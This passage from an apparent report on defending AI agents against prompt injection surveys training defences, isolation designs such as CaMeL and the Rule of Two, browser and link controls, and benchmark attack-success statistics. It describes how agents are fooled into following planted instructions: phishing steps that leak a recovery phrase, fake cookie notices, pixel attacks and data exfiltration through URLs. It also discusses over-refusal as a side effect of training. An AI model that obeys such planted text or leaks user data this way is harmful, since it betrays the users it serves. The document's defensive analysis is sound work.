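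A model can also score well because the attacker used in the test has no new kinds of attack to try. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find classes of attack that GPT-Red did not. OpenAI also chose the scenarios and defined success, while outside attackers use different methods and have no reason to keep to those scenarios or that definition. At the internal rate of 0.21% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 15 independent attempts would be about 3%, but the estimate for Astra was 8.5% with attacks collected by Gray Swan, an outside security company. Because the scenarios differed, the internal figure may still be right for OpenAI's own tests, but it doesn't carry over to other attackers.

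An internal attacker can be a harder test than an outsider in one respect, because it can be given access to the agent's hidden reasoning, which outsiders can't see. OpenAI's attacker for Atlas could read that reasoning after every attempt.

Anthropic also uses reinforcement learning. It places injections in simulated web content and rewards Claude for identifying them and refusing to follow them, even when the text sounds official or urgent. In the adaptive browser test described earlier, Anthropic found that attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 13.8% against Sonnet 4.5 without added safeguards. The figures don't show how vulnerable either model would have been without the training.

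Anthropic wrote at the time that human researchers "consistently outperform automated systems" at finding creative attacks, which seems to conflict with GPT-Red's 84%. GPT-Red came later and may be better than the systems Anthropic had in mind. Or automated attackers may be better than people at working through a fixed list of scenarios but worse at thinking of new ones.

### When the agent should do what the page says

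The rule "ignore all instructions in data" fails on some simple tasks. If a user asks for a clearer version of the sentence "Shut the windows before you go", the agent should rewrite the sentence, not ignore it or try to carry it out. Chen and colleagues checked 50 examples of this kind and found that the original Llama model treated the command as text to rewrite in 16% of them, while the version trained with SecAlign did so in 52%.

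The rule could instead mean that the agent may read and discuss instructions but never act on them. This would rule out following the installation guide mentioned earlier, along with many other ordinary tasks, such as filling in a form that requires the day before the month, or changing the three slides listed in a colleague's email. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the related point that a model can't recognise hostile text by checking whether the text affected its behaviour, because useful text does that too.

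Earlier benchmarks mostly avoided this problem. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) criticised them for leaving out helpful instructions from third parties, and wrote 60 tasks that include such instructions, alongside 560 injection cases. *AutoDojo* (2026) sorted the 60 tasks by how much the user leaves open. The user fully specified only 18, left details open in 30, and left the choice of action open in 12. The invoice task belongs with the 30 that leave details open, because the user wants the agent to take the amount and the account number from the bill.

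A more workable rule makes the user the only source of permission. *Standing, Not Truth* (2026) quotes this rule from AIRGuard, another defence, under which untrusted content may inform the agent's reasoning but "must not authorize side effects". So the agent can use an invoice's account number if the user asked it to pay the invoice, but it can't forward confidential messages if only the attacker asked for that. The rule is coherent and probably close to what providers want their models to learn.

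Training gives less protection when the user tells the agent to follow someone else's instructions. In a task from *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), the user asks the agent to follow the steps in an email about a frozen account. The email is a phishing message, and the steps end with the agent typing the user's secret recovery phrase into a criminal's website. The user authorised this in words, so the agent has to work out that the user wanted a working account and would never have agreed to the steps if they had understood them. *You Told Me to Do It* (2026) describes the same problem with software documentation, where a planted step looks like part of the installation the user requested.

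A false statement such as "Our bank details have changed" is harder to train against than an injected instruction because, like a forged invoice, it contains no instruction for the model to ignore. An agent that believes it and pays the new account has still ranked every instruction correctly. Training can make the agent more suspicious of such statements, but the agent can't know from its training whether a particular statement is true.

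### What the training costs in usefulness

On the tests that researchers have published, resisting injections costs fairly little:

| Training | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ, Llama-7B | Answers judged better than a reference model's | 67.2% | 67.6% |
| StruQ, Mistral-7B | The same | 80.0% | 78.7% |
| SecAlign, Llama3-8B | General knowledge test (MMLU) | 65.3% | 63.1% |
| IH-Challenge, GPT-5-Mini | Chat answers judged better than those of OpenAI's o1 | 71% | 66% |
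| IH-Challenge, GPT-5-Mini | Advanced science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 83% | 83% |

GPT-5-Mini's chat quality dropped after training, but its security improved. When people attacked the model and adapted to its answers, it resisted 88.2% of the time, up from 63.8% before training.

Over-refusal is a particular risk because a model can earn rewards with a shortcut, such as refusing whenever a password appears. Guo and colleagues countered this by including harmless tasks that looked forbidden and counting refusals as failures. The model's score on such tasks rose from 79% to 100%, but its score on a similar set from another source fell from 91% to 90%. The extra training thus prevented new over-refusal but did not clearly reduce it on the second set.

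OpenAI says that GPT-Red's training did not affect normal capabilities and that it tested for over-refusal, but its announcement gives no figures. Standard tests of knowledge and chat would also miss the loss that matters most for agents, because these tests rarely require a model to follow directions it finds on a page. A model could keep its score on science questions and still ignore a colleague's list of corrections. Researchers can detect this loss by running AgentDyn's tasks without any attack, as *SecPO* (2026), a newer adversarial training method, does.

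## Can a system limit the harm when the model is fooled?

Training doesn't stop every injection, so a careful developer assumes the model will sometimes obey an attacker and denies it something the attacker needs: data worth stealing, the authority to act, or a way to send anything out.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers' lies will work, so the employer's software limits how much the worker can refund. OpenAI thinks the most effective injections now resemble such lies more than crude commands. One example, a planted email from 2025, worked on ChatGPT 50% of the time in testing. OpenAI adds that filters don't usually catch attacks this well developed.

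OpenAI analyses these attacks in terms of sources and sinks. A source is a way to influence the agent, such as an email. A sink is an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as following a link or sending a message. An attacker needs both, so a developer who can't control what strangers write can still restrict what the agent can do after reading it.

### The rule of two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this idea into a test that developers can apply to a design. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of these three properties within a session:

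- A: it processes untrustworthy input
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside world

If a task needs all three and can't continue in a fresh session, a person should approve the agent's actions or the developer should add another reliable check.

The invoice task has all three properties, because the agent reads email that anyone could have sent (A), has access to the mailbox (B) and makes a payment (C). The developer could mostly remove A by letting the agent read only messages from the supplier's known address. The developer can't remove B, because the invoice is in the mailbox. To remove C, the developer could have the agent prepare the payment for the user to submit, but would also have to stop the agent from sending email.

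Another option is to split the task. One session reads the mailbox, without being able to send anything, and fills in the payee, the amount and the account number. A new session then makes the payment from those fields, without access to the email. A field that accepts only digits blocks an instruction to forward confidential messages, but an attacker can still get a false account number through it.

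Meta also allows an agent to change its properties during a session. For example, it could research something on the open web without private data, then lose the ability to communicate before gaining access to internal systems. The switch has to be one-way because an injection from the web may still be in the agent's context. This order doesn't suit the invoice task, in which the agent has to act on the outside world last.

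The rule is easy to apply but coarse. Access to one supplier account and access to a whole mailbox both count as property B, although an attacker could do far more with the mailbox. An agent without private data can still bother other people by submitting forms or posting spam. Meta says the rule doesn't cover spam, misinformation or the agent's own mistakes, and that a design can still fail if the user confirms a warning without reading it.

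### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, separates the model that decides what to do from the model that reads untrusted text. Willison had proposed this separation in 2023. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) explains CaMeL and adapts it to agents that work from a screen.

In the original, the agent calls functions with clear meanings, such as one that sends an email to a given address:

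1. A planning model receives the user's request and a list of the available functions. It writes a complete program for the task in a language similar to Python, before anything has been read from the web or the mailbox.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line.
3. When a line needs information from untrusted text, the interpreter calls a second, quarantined model. This model reads the text and returns a value, such as an amount, which the interpreter stores. It can't call functions or change the program.
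4. The interpreter tags each value with where it came from and who may read it. These tags are called capabilities.
5. Before a function runs, the interpreter checks the tags against security policies that someone has written in advance. A policy could block an email that would send a confidential document to an unauthorised person, even if the address came from a planted instruction.

An ordinary agent chooses each step from the standing instructions *s*, the user's request *u* and the web content *w*. In CaMeL, *w* plays no part in writing the program:

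program = Planner(*s*, *u*)

actions = program(*q*₁, *q*₂, …, *q*ₙ), where *q*ᵢ = Reader(*w*ᵢ)

An attacker who controls some of the web content can influence the values *q*, but the program is already fixed. If the supplier's email contains an instruction to forward every confidential message, the instruction has no effect because no line of the program forwards messages. Untrusted text can't add actions to the plan or change their order, a property called control flow integrity.

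The quarantined model can still return false values. If an email gives a criminal's account number, the model will return it and the program will pay that account. Only a policy can prevent this, for example by allowing payments only to known payees. Someone who knows the field has to write each policy, and people differ in what they want to share and with whom.

### Planning for a screen nobody has seen

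A computer use agent normally needs a new screenshot to choose each click. Foerster and colleagues argue that everything can still be planned in advance because screens, though they vary a lot, are fairly predictable. For example, the planner can write one set of instructions for a page covered by a cookie notice and another for the page without it.

Their planner follows a routine of observing, verifying and acting. For the invoice task, part of its program might do the following:

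1. Have the perception model describe the screen.
2. Have a quarantined model compare that description with the statement "A webmail inbox is open" and answer yes, no or unknown.
3. If the answer is yes, get the position of the search box from the perception model, click there and type the supplier's name.
4. If it isn't, check whether a browser is open, and either go to the webmail address or start the browser.
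5. Check whether the screen changed after the click. If it didn't, look for the search box again with a different description.

The interpreter uses the answers to choose between branches, and the planner never receives them. The planner therefore has to prepare for many possibilities, and its programs averaged 213 lines, with 41 function calls and 40 branches. About half the steps were fallbacks that didn't run. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use functions instead of a screen, the averages were 52 lines, five calls and four branches.

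A version without the routine solved 11 of 60 tasks within three attempts. The version that used it, along with general advice on things like cookie notices, solved 35.

### How an attacker can still choose the branch

The guarantee covers less when an agent clicks on a screen than when it calls functions. The program determines when a click happens, but the perception model supplies the coordinates. If those are wrong, a planned click on "Next" could land on "Delete". A policy can forbid a function that deletes files, but it can't do much about a click whose effect depends on the page. Foerster and colleagues therefore tested their design without policies.

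The remaining weakness is called branch steering, where an attacker deceives the perception model so that the program takes a branch that is in the plan but wrong for the situation. In one demonstration, an advert imitated a cookie notice. Most plans for web tasks include a step for closing such notices, so the agent clicked the advert and arrived at the attacker's page. In another demonstration, calculated changes to an advert's pixels made the perception model choose the wrong link and give a plausible reason for it. That attack used the internals of the perception model, which anyone can download.

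How difficult such an attack is depends on what the plan already contains:

| Attacker's aim | What the plan must contain | Wrong answers needed from the perception model |
|---|---|---|
| Send the agent to a malicious site | A routine step, such as closing a cookie notice | One |
| Make the task fail | A step that looks for something on the screen | One |
| Redirect a payment | A payment, made while the agent is logged in | At least two that fit together |
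| Steal data | A step that reads data and a later one that sends it | At least two that fit together |
| Add an action that isn't in the plan | Not applicable | Impossible |

The invoice task is hard to protect because its plan includes a payment, so a forged bill works even if the perception model makes no mistake.

The researchers tried two extra checks against branch steering. The first compared the perception model's answer with the page's structure. It flagged six of ten fake cookie notices but also raised false alarms on four of 17 ordinary tasks. The second added a model from a different company to examine the screenshot. This combination flagged five of ten more advanced fakes and raised false alarms on three of the 17 tasks. The pixel attack got past both checks. The samples are small, but they suggest that the checks have the same weaknesses as other detectors, while the ban on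 new actions holds however persuasive the attacker's text is.

### What happens to task success

Foerster and colleagues first ran three models on OSWorld as ordinary agents. They then tested the isolated design on the tasks each model had solved, with that model as the perception model. They also tested one of the three, the small open model UI-TARS, on all 339 tasks that OSWorld can check automatically.

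| Perception model and tasks | Solved without isolation, one attempt | Isolated, first attempt | Isolated, within three attempts | Isolated, within five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 109 tasks | 109 | 31 (28.4%) | 57 (52.3%) | 62 (56.9%) |
| OpenCUA-32B, 76 tasks | 76 | 22 (28.9%) | 37 (48.7%) | 48 (63.2%) |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, 60 tasks | 60 | 25 (41.7%) | 35 (58.3%) | 39 (65.0%) |
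| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, all 339 tasks | 60 | 51 (15.0%) | 77 (22.7%) | Not tested |

The paper's headline result is that the design keeps up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. That is Claude's score within five attempts, and its score on the first attempt was only 28%. A task counts as solved if any attempt succeeds, so in practice someone would have to recognise the successful one. Repeated attempts are fine for changing a font on a test machine but much less acceptable for paying an invoice, since a failed attempt may already have sent the money to the wrong place.

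In one respect, the 57% figure may be too low. The researchers tested Claude only on tasks it had solved without isolation, so the isolated version couldn't get credit for any others. With UI-TARS, the isolated version solved 77 of all 339 tasks within three attempts, including at least 17 that the ordinary agent had failed.

The paper also reports an improvement of up to 19% for small open models, but that figure compares three attempts with isolation to one attempt without it. With one attempt each, isolation reduced the number of solved tasks from 60 to 51, even though the isolated version had help from a separate planning model.

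The choice of planner mattered much more than the choice of perception model. With the three perception models, the system solved 39, 40 and 41 of the same 60 tasks within five attempts. When the researchers compared nine planners on 17 tasks, GPT-5 solved 12 and the weakest two solved four, so better planners may recover some of the lost performance. But the researchers limited the ordinary agents to 15 steps. Claude scored 37.7% on OSWorld under that limit, while its published score with 50 steps is 58.1%. The loss relative to an unrestricted agent is therefore probably larger than the table shows.

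The isolated design used 1.88 times as many tokens as the ordinary agent, or 6.57 times with both extra checks. Fides, a related design, has the planner write one line at a time and hides most results from it. Fides solved about as many tasks but used 29.6 times as many tokens, because the planner had to reprocess the history at every step.

### Tasks that can't be planned in advance

Some tasks can't work this way because the steps are in untrusted text. If a user asks an agent to make the changes listed in a colleague's email, the planner can write a line that reads the email, but it can't write the lines that make the changes. Following an installation guide has the same problem. Showing the planner the text would solve this but would also expose the planner to any injection in the text.

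Unfamiliar websites are also difficult, because the planner has to guess the route through a site before seeing it. In one OSWorld task, the agent has to browse the natural products database on drugs.com. The right link is several levels down, and the titles in the site's search results don't mention it. A person would find it by looking around, but planners tended to leave the site and look for a different database unless they were strongly instructed to stay.

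Vague requests cause similar trouble. "Increase font here" means little to a model that can't see what "here" refers to. Users could name the program and the file, though this gives up some of the convenience of an agent that can see the screen.

Writing the plan in advance also lets the user or a separate program inspect it before anything happens, although few users could check 213 lines of code. It can improve privacy too, because a commercial planner never receives the screen's contents and an open perception model can run on the user's own computer.

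### Limits built into Chrome

Google's agent in Chrome lets its planning model read web pages but limits what that model can do. One limit is a separate model called the User Alignment Critic, which Parker says was partly inspired by CaMeL. The critic checks each proposed action against the user's goal and can veto it. It receives a description of the action but no unfiltered page content, so text on a page can't reach it directly. After a veto, the planning model gets feedback and tries again. If it fails repeatedly, the planning model can return control to the user.

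Auto mode's classifier relies on a similar separation, and both it and the critic can miss a harmful action that fits the user's task. In the invoice task, the critic should veto an attempt to forward confidential messages, which has nothing to do with paying a bill. But it might allow the agent to type an attacker's account number into the payee field, since filling in that field is part of the task. Parker doesn't report how often the critic stops attacks or blocks legitimate actions.

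Chrome also restricts the agent to origins relevant to the task. Each session has a list of read-only origins, whose pages the agent may read, and a list of read-writable origins, where it may also click and type. Chrome doesn't show the model content from any other origin, even if it appears in a frame on an approved page. A gating function that isn't exposed to web content decides whether to add a new origin. These restrictions restore some of the separation that the same-origin policy provides for ordinary scripts.

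In December 2025, Chrome had only a simpler version that tracked the read-writable list. This may explain why Roesner and Kohlbrenner found in early 2026 that Chrome's agent could read frames from other origins.

Even the full design wouldn't fully protect the invoice task. The agent needs to type in both the webmail and the supplier's site, so both have to be read-writable. An injection could therefore still make it email the user's messages to a criminal from the webmail, though not post them on the criminal's website. Limits on sites work best when none of the approved sites lets the agent contact strangers. They can also interfere with honest tasks, for example if a shop sends customers to another company's site to pay and the gating function doesn't recognise that site as relevant.

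### Logged-out browsing and isolated machines

An agent can't misuse a login it doesn't have. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* describes a logged-out mode in which the agent doesn't use the browser's existing cookies and isn't logged in to any account unless the user specifically approves it. The user loses little in this mode when the agent compares train times or product reviews, though the results may be less personal and the agent can't see member prices or past orders.

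Logged-out mode, like a separate browser, protects less in the invoice task because the user would have to approve two logins. But the agent still starts without access to the user's other accounts, such as a bank or social media account open in the same browser.

Running the agent on an isolated machine protects the user's own computer. RedTeamCUA showed that text on a web page could lead an agent to damage local files or send them out. If the isolated machine holds only copies of the files the task needs, the same attack could reach only those copies. The user has to set up the machine and move files in and out, and the isolation doesn't protect any online account the agent logs in to. Atlas gets part of this protection more simply by not letting its agent run code, download files or use other apps on the computer.

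### Controls on links

An agent can leak data just by opening a link, because the address itself can contain the data. If an injection causes the agent to put a customer's name into an address on the attacker's site, the site receives the name as soon as the agent requests the page. This can happen in the background, for example when the agent loads an image.

A list of trusted sites doesn't fully solve this. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that many reputable sites have links that redirect elsewhere, and that a strict list would produce so many warnings that people would learn to click through them.

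OpenAI instead checks the exact address against an index of public web pages. The index comes from a crawler with no access to users' conversations or accounts, so an address already in it is unlikely to contain a particular user's secrets. The agent can open indexed addresses automatically. For any other address, the system prompts the agent to try a different site or warns the user. OpenAI uses this mechanism for page visits and bookmarks in Atlas.

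The check causes little trouble for public research but is awkward for personal tasks. A supplier's payment link containing the customer's own invoice number wouldn't be in a public index, so a legitimate link could trigger a warning. OpenAI also limits the guarantee to data in the address. It doesn't cover text that the agent types into a form, which is an obvious way for data to leak when the agent's job is filling in forms.

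*OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, notes that small amounts of data could still leak and suggests stopping the agent from visiting the same address repeatedly in one session. It also warns that developers of other OpenAI features might not know to use the check.

### Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode is OpenAI's strictest protection of this kind. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) presented it in February as a setting for a small group of people at high risk, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations. OpenAI began offering it to personal accounts in June.

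The setting limits web browsing to cached pages, so no live request can carry data to an attacker. It also turns off file downloads, Deep Research and agent mode. OpenAI says it disables some features entirely because it can't provide "strong deterministic guarantees of data safety" for them. A user who wants this level of protection therefore has to give up the computer use agent.

According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, an injection in a cached page or uploaded file can still make an answer wrong. Data may also leave through connected apps. In company workspaces, administrators choose which apps remain available, and OpenAI advises them not to allow actions whose effects an attacker could see. Users of personal accounts can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat, and it doesn't change Codex's network access.

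A flaw in the surrounding software can defeat even a fixed restriction. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reported that the security company Check Point had found a flaw in another ChatGPT feature that let data out despite Lockdown Mode. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September. Unlike a model's susceptibility to deception, a flaw like this can be repaired once someone finds it.

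### Fitting the limits to the task

Isolation is least likely to prevent harms in which the agent takes a permitted action with a false value. The agent might pay the wrong account, recommend the wrong product or give a biased summary, while every step looks like part of the task. Isolation also doesn't help when the user has bad intentions or the agent misreads an amount.

For payments, the most useful limits may therefore be in the accounts instead of the agent. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises companies that a valid login doesn't establish which actions an agent is authorised to take. In the invoice task, the agent could have its own mailbox login that can read messages but not send them. The payment account could allow payments only to payees the user has already saved, and only up to a set amount. Like the limit on refunds, these rules would apply even if the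 model were fooled.

With these limits, an attacker who fools the agent might get a real supplier paid twice, which is annoying but usually fixable. The user has to add each new supplier by hand and write any replies to them, a small inconvenience for a narrow, repetitive task. The same limits would prevent most of what someone wants from an agent told to "deal with my email", because that job requires reading and answering strangers' messages. That agent's safety would depend much more on the model's own resistance to prompt injection and on how carefully the user checks its work.

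## How robust are today's agents, and what do the published numbers mean?

In early September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both published results for their newest models on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Claude Fable 5.1 and 8.5% of the time against GPT-6 Astra. But in another test in Anthropic's safety report, the attack success rate against Fable 5.1 was 56.87%. Most of the difference between Fable 5.1's two results comes from who was attacking and which model ended up answering.

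### The competition behind the benchmark

Gray Swan collects attacks through public competitions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one with a $40,000 prize pool, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Gray Swan designed the scenarios with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper, so this is not a fully independent test of those companies' models.

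The agent called software tools in 18 of the 41 scenarios, wrote code in 15 and operated a graphical interface in eight. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to check urgent emails, and the attacker writes part of a marketing message in the inbox. The attack succeeds if the agent marks an email about a critical deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary.

To count as successful, most attacks also had to stay hidden from the user. Software checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and in most scenarios a language model then checked that the agent's final reply didn't reveal the attack. The success rates therefore leave out many cases in which the agent obeyed the attacker but the user could have noticed.

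No model resisted every attack. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini's rate rose to 16.2% when it operated a graphical interface. Even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. Participants kept succeeding at a roughly steady rate, so they had apparently not run out of ideas when the competition ended.

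The participants could read the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages that a real attacker would usually lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks of this kind. But the rates also depend on how people used the site, because every rough draft a participant tried counted as an attempt.

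The researchers then replayed 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 also worked on every other model, at rates from 44% to 81%. Attacks that had succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. A benchmark full of attacks that work on weak models would therefore make a strong model look almost perfect.

### The September results

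For the benchmark in Anthropic's report, Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks that transferred well between models, covering 37 scenarios. It ran them against newer models and estimated the chance of at least one success within a given number of attempts:

| | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

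In Anthropic's comparison, the best model from another company was Gemini 3.7 Flash, with a rate of 9.2% at 15 attempts. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%. OpenAI reported 8.5% for Astra, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Fable 5.1 was more vulnerable in graphical computer use than its average suggests. At 15 attempts, its attack success rate was 4.1% in graphical computer use, compared with 0.3% in coding and 0.0% with software tools. These figures are based on only five successful attacks in 7,124 runs, according to Anthropic's counts, so a few more successes in the graphical scenarios would have changed the 4.1% considerably.

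### Why one model can have two scores

In July, The Decoder reported an attack success rate of 2.0% at 15 attempts for Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark. In September, the rate for the same model was 4.8%. Gray Swan had by then expanded the benchmark from 28 scenarios to 37 and added 670 attacks. The September runs were also the first to include fallback to older Claude models.

On the same set of attacks, attempts succeed about a fifth as often against Fable 5.1 as against Opus 5. Comparing Opus 5's July score with Fable 5.1's September score would make the improvement look smaller, with attacks succeeding half as often. Comparing figures from different reports can therefore hide progress as well as exaggerate it.

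The extra scenarios became available because Anthropic stopped reporting results for some older models that participants had attacked in recent competitions. People tailor their attacks to the models they are targeting, which puts those models at a disadvantage in the benchmark compared with new models that the attacks weren't written for.

The Anthropic and OpenAI tests in September were more alike. OpenAI used 1,810 attacks and Anthropic used 1,804, all from the same year's competitions. But OpenAI tested a "safeguards-enabled checkpoint" of Astra, while the Claude models had no safeguards specific to prompt injection, only the general classifiers that trigger fallback. This difference should favour Astra, if anything, so Fable 5.1 probably resisted these attacks better.

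That lead may not carry over to other attacks. In its *FrontierBreach* benchmark, the security vendor PromptArmor hides attacks in long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. The attacks succeeded 10.0% of the time against the newer Claude Fable 5.2, 7.6% against Astra and 2.4% against Gemini 4 Carbon. The margins of error for Fable 5.2 and Astra are about four percentage points each, so the results don't show which of the two is more robust. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra aren't on the leaderboard.

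The two benchmarks do agree about OpenAI's progress. PromptArmor gives Sol a rate of 33.3%, so Astra's improvement is large on both.

### Anthropic's tests of its own agents

Anthropic also tested Fable 5.1 separately in computer use, browsing and coding. For computer use and coding, the attacker was Shade, an automated tool from Gray Swan that improves its attacks through search, reinforcement learning and advice from people. Shade had 200 attempts at each scenario, while the browser test allowed ten. Anthropic ran each test with and without extra protection. The extra protection was auto mode in the browser and injection probes in the other two.

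| | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with a success | Attempts, with protection | Scenarios, with protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browser | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Coding, original attacker | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |

In the computer use test, two of 2,800 attack attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1, each in a different one of the 14 scenarios. The failure rate is therefore 0.07% by attempt or 14% by scenario. Five attempts succeeded against Opus 5, all in the same scenario, so it did worse than Fable 5.1 by attempt but better by scenario. Anthropic reasonably treats the difference as noise. With so few scenarios, the share in which this attacker could succeed against Fable 5.1 in a larger test might plausibly be anywhere from 2% to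 43%.

Letting the model reason before acting made a clearer difference. Attacks on Opus 5 in computer use succeeded 0.18% of the time with thinking on and 3.57% with it off. A developer who turns thinking off to save time or money may therefore see a much higher attack success rate than the headline figure.

For the browser test, Anthropic kept the 110 environments out of training and made sure the agent always encountered the attack. Of 1,100 attempts, 29 succeeded without safeguards, and none succeeded with auto mode. The setup without safeguards is artificial, because Anthropic's Cowork app always runs the probes, even when auto mode is off.

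Professional testers developed the attacks in this test against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then used them on newer models, including Fable 5.1. The 8.0% rate against Opus 4.5 in late 2025 came from an attacker that could adapt to the model, so the fall to 2.64% doesn't measure progress.

In the coding tests, the measured success rate depended heavily on the attacker's strength. Gray Swan trained a stronger version of its Shade attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, but used the same 40 scenarios. The success rate rose from 2.68% to 90.93% against Opus 5 with thinking, and from 0.3% to 19.47% against Sonnet 5, a smaller model. The models were unchanged, so the original attacker had missed most of the attacks that could succeed.

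Anthropic calls the stronger attacker's conditions highly permissive because the attacker trained on the same scenarios used in the test. A real attacker rarely knows the task so well, and 200 attempts might attract attention. Even under these conditions, the probes stopped more than three quarters of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded against Fable 5.1, but the attacker still got through at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

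### When an older model takes over

In Fable 5.1's test, the stronger coding attacker succeeded only when the fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. The hacking classifier sent about 64% of the requests to Opus 4.8, probably because coding tasks with planted attacks often look like hacking. Fable 5.1 answered the other 2,826 itself. The published figures imply that nearly nine in ten attempts succeeded when Opus 4.8 answered.

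The browser test shows the same problem on a smaller scale. Opus 4.8 answered in 11% of the attempts but accounted for 20 of the 29 successful attacks. Attacks succeeded in about 17% of the attempts in which it answered, compared with less than 1% when Fable 5.1 handled the whole attempt. On the Gray Swan benchmark, fallback made no visible difference. Attacks succeeded in one of 1,653 runs with fallback and four of 5,471 without it.

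A likely explanation is that the coding and browser attackers had practised on earlier Claude models. Their attacks suited Opus 4.8 much better than a collection that Gray Swan had chosen because it worked on many companies' models. The comparison also isn't a fair experiment, since the classifier doesn't pick requests at random. The scenarios that set it off may already have been easier to attack, in which case Fable 5.1's perfect record on the rest slightly overstates its robustness.

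Even so, a safeguard against malicious users seems to have made honest users more vulnerable to malicious third parties. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the newer model still hands flagged hacking requests to Opus 4.8 in most applications. Developers who use the model directly have to set up this fallback themselves, so they could have the agent stop when a request is flagged instead of continuing with access to the user's logins.

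Fallback matters less for ordinary computer use, because an agent that pays an invoice has little reason to touch on hacking or biology. In Anthropic's graphical test, fallback affected 10% of Fable 5.1's requests and one of the two successes.

### What repeated attempts add

The formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, holds only if the attempts are independent. Results for two earlier Claude models show how far off it can be. The rates for Opus 4.5 are from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6 are from Anthropic's February 2026 tests, which VentureBeat covered.

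| | Rate for one attempt | Number of attempts | Reported rate | Rate if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99.2% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | almost 100% |

If attack attempts on Opus 4.6 were independent, eight would be enough to reach a 79% success rate, and the chance of 200 attempts all failing would be 0.822^200, or about one in 10^17. In reality, the attacker still failed about a fifth of the time after 200 attempts.

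A better calculation gives each scenario *i* its own success rate *p*ᵢ, since some are much easier to attack than others. If attempts within a scenario are independent,

rate after *k* attempts = 1 − average of (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*k*

This is never higher than the simple formula's result for the same average *p*, and it can be much lower. Suppose there were 14 scenarios, as in Anthropic's computer use test for Fable 5.1. If attacks never worked in three of them and worked 22.7% of the time in the other 11, the average success rate for one attempt would be 17.8%. After 200 attempts, the attacker would almost certainly have succeeded in all 11, or 78.6% of the scenarios. This pattern reproduces both reported numbers, though others would too.

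A single average therefore describes hardly any user's risk. Someone whose task resembles one of the three safe scenarios could face thousands of these attacks without harm, while someone whose task resembles one of the other 11 would probably be harmed within a few attempts. The rate for 200 attempts also can't be calculated from the rate for 15, so someone has to run the longer test.

### What zero successes can rule out

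Auto mode's result in the browser test, no successes in 1,100 attempts, doesn't show that the true rate is zero. The usual approach is to find the highest rate that would still produce no successes 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^1100 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.27%

A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of attempts. If the attempts were independent, a rate above about 0.27% is therefore unlikely, but the test can't distinguish 0.2% from zero.

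The attempts probably weren't independent, because each environment received ten of them. Without safeguards, the 29 successes fell in only ten environments. If they had been scattered at random, they would have fallen in about 26. In the extreme case, where ten attempts at one environment reveal no more than one does, the test has only 110 results:

(1 − *p*)^110 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 2.7%

The highest plausible rate is therefore between 0.27% and 2.7%, and the clustering suggests that it is closer to the top of that range. This matters because, as Anthropic points out, an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If all thousand users had agents that read it, a rate of 0.27% would mean about three victims and a rate of 2.7% about 27.

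More attempts would narrow the range, but only for attacks like those in the test. In June, Willison (2026) discussed an assistant running on Opus 4.6 that had withstood 6,000 attempts. By the same calculation, a success rate above 0.05% would be unlikely for similar attacks. Willison still advised against using such a system where an injection could do irreversible damage, because the failed attempts provide "no guarantees" against a more sophisticated approach. The jump from 2.68% to 90.93% in Anthropic's coding tests supports this advice.

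### Progress since 2025

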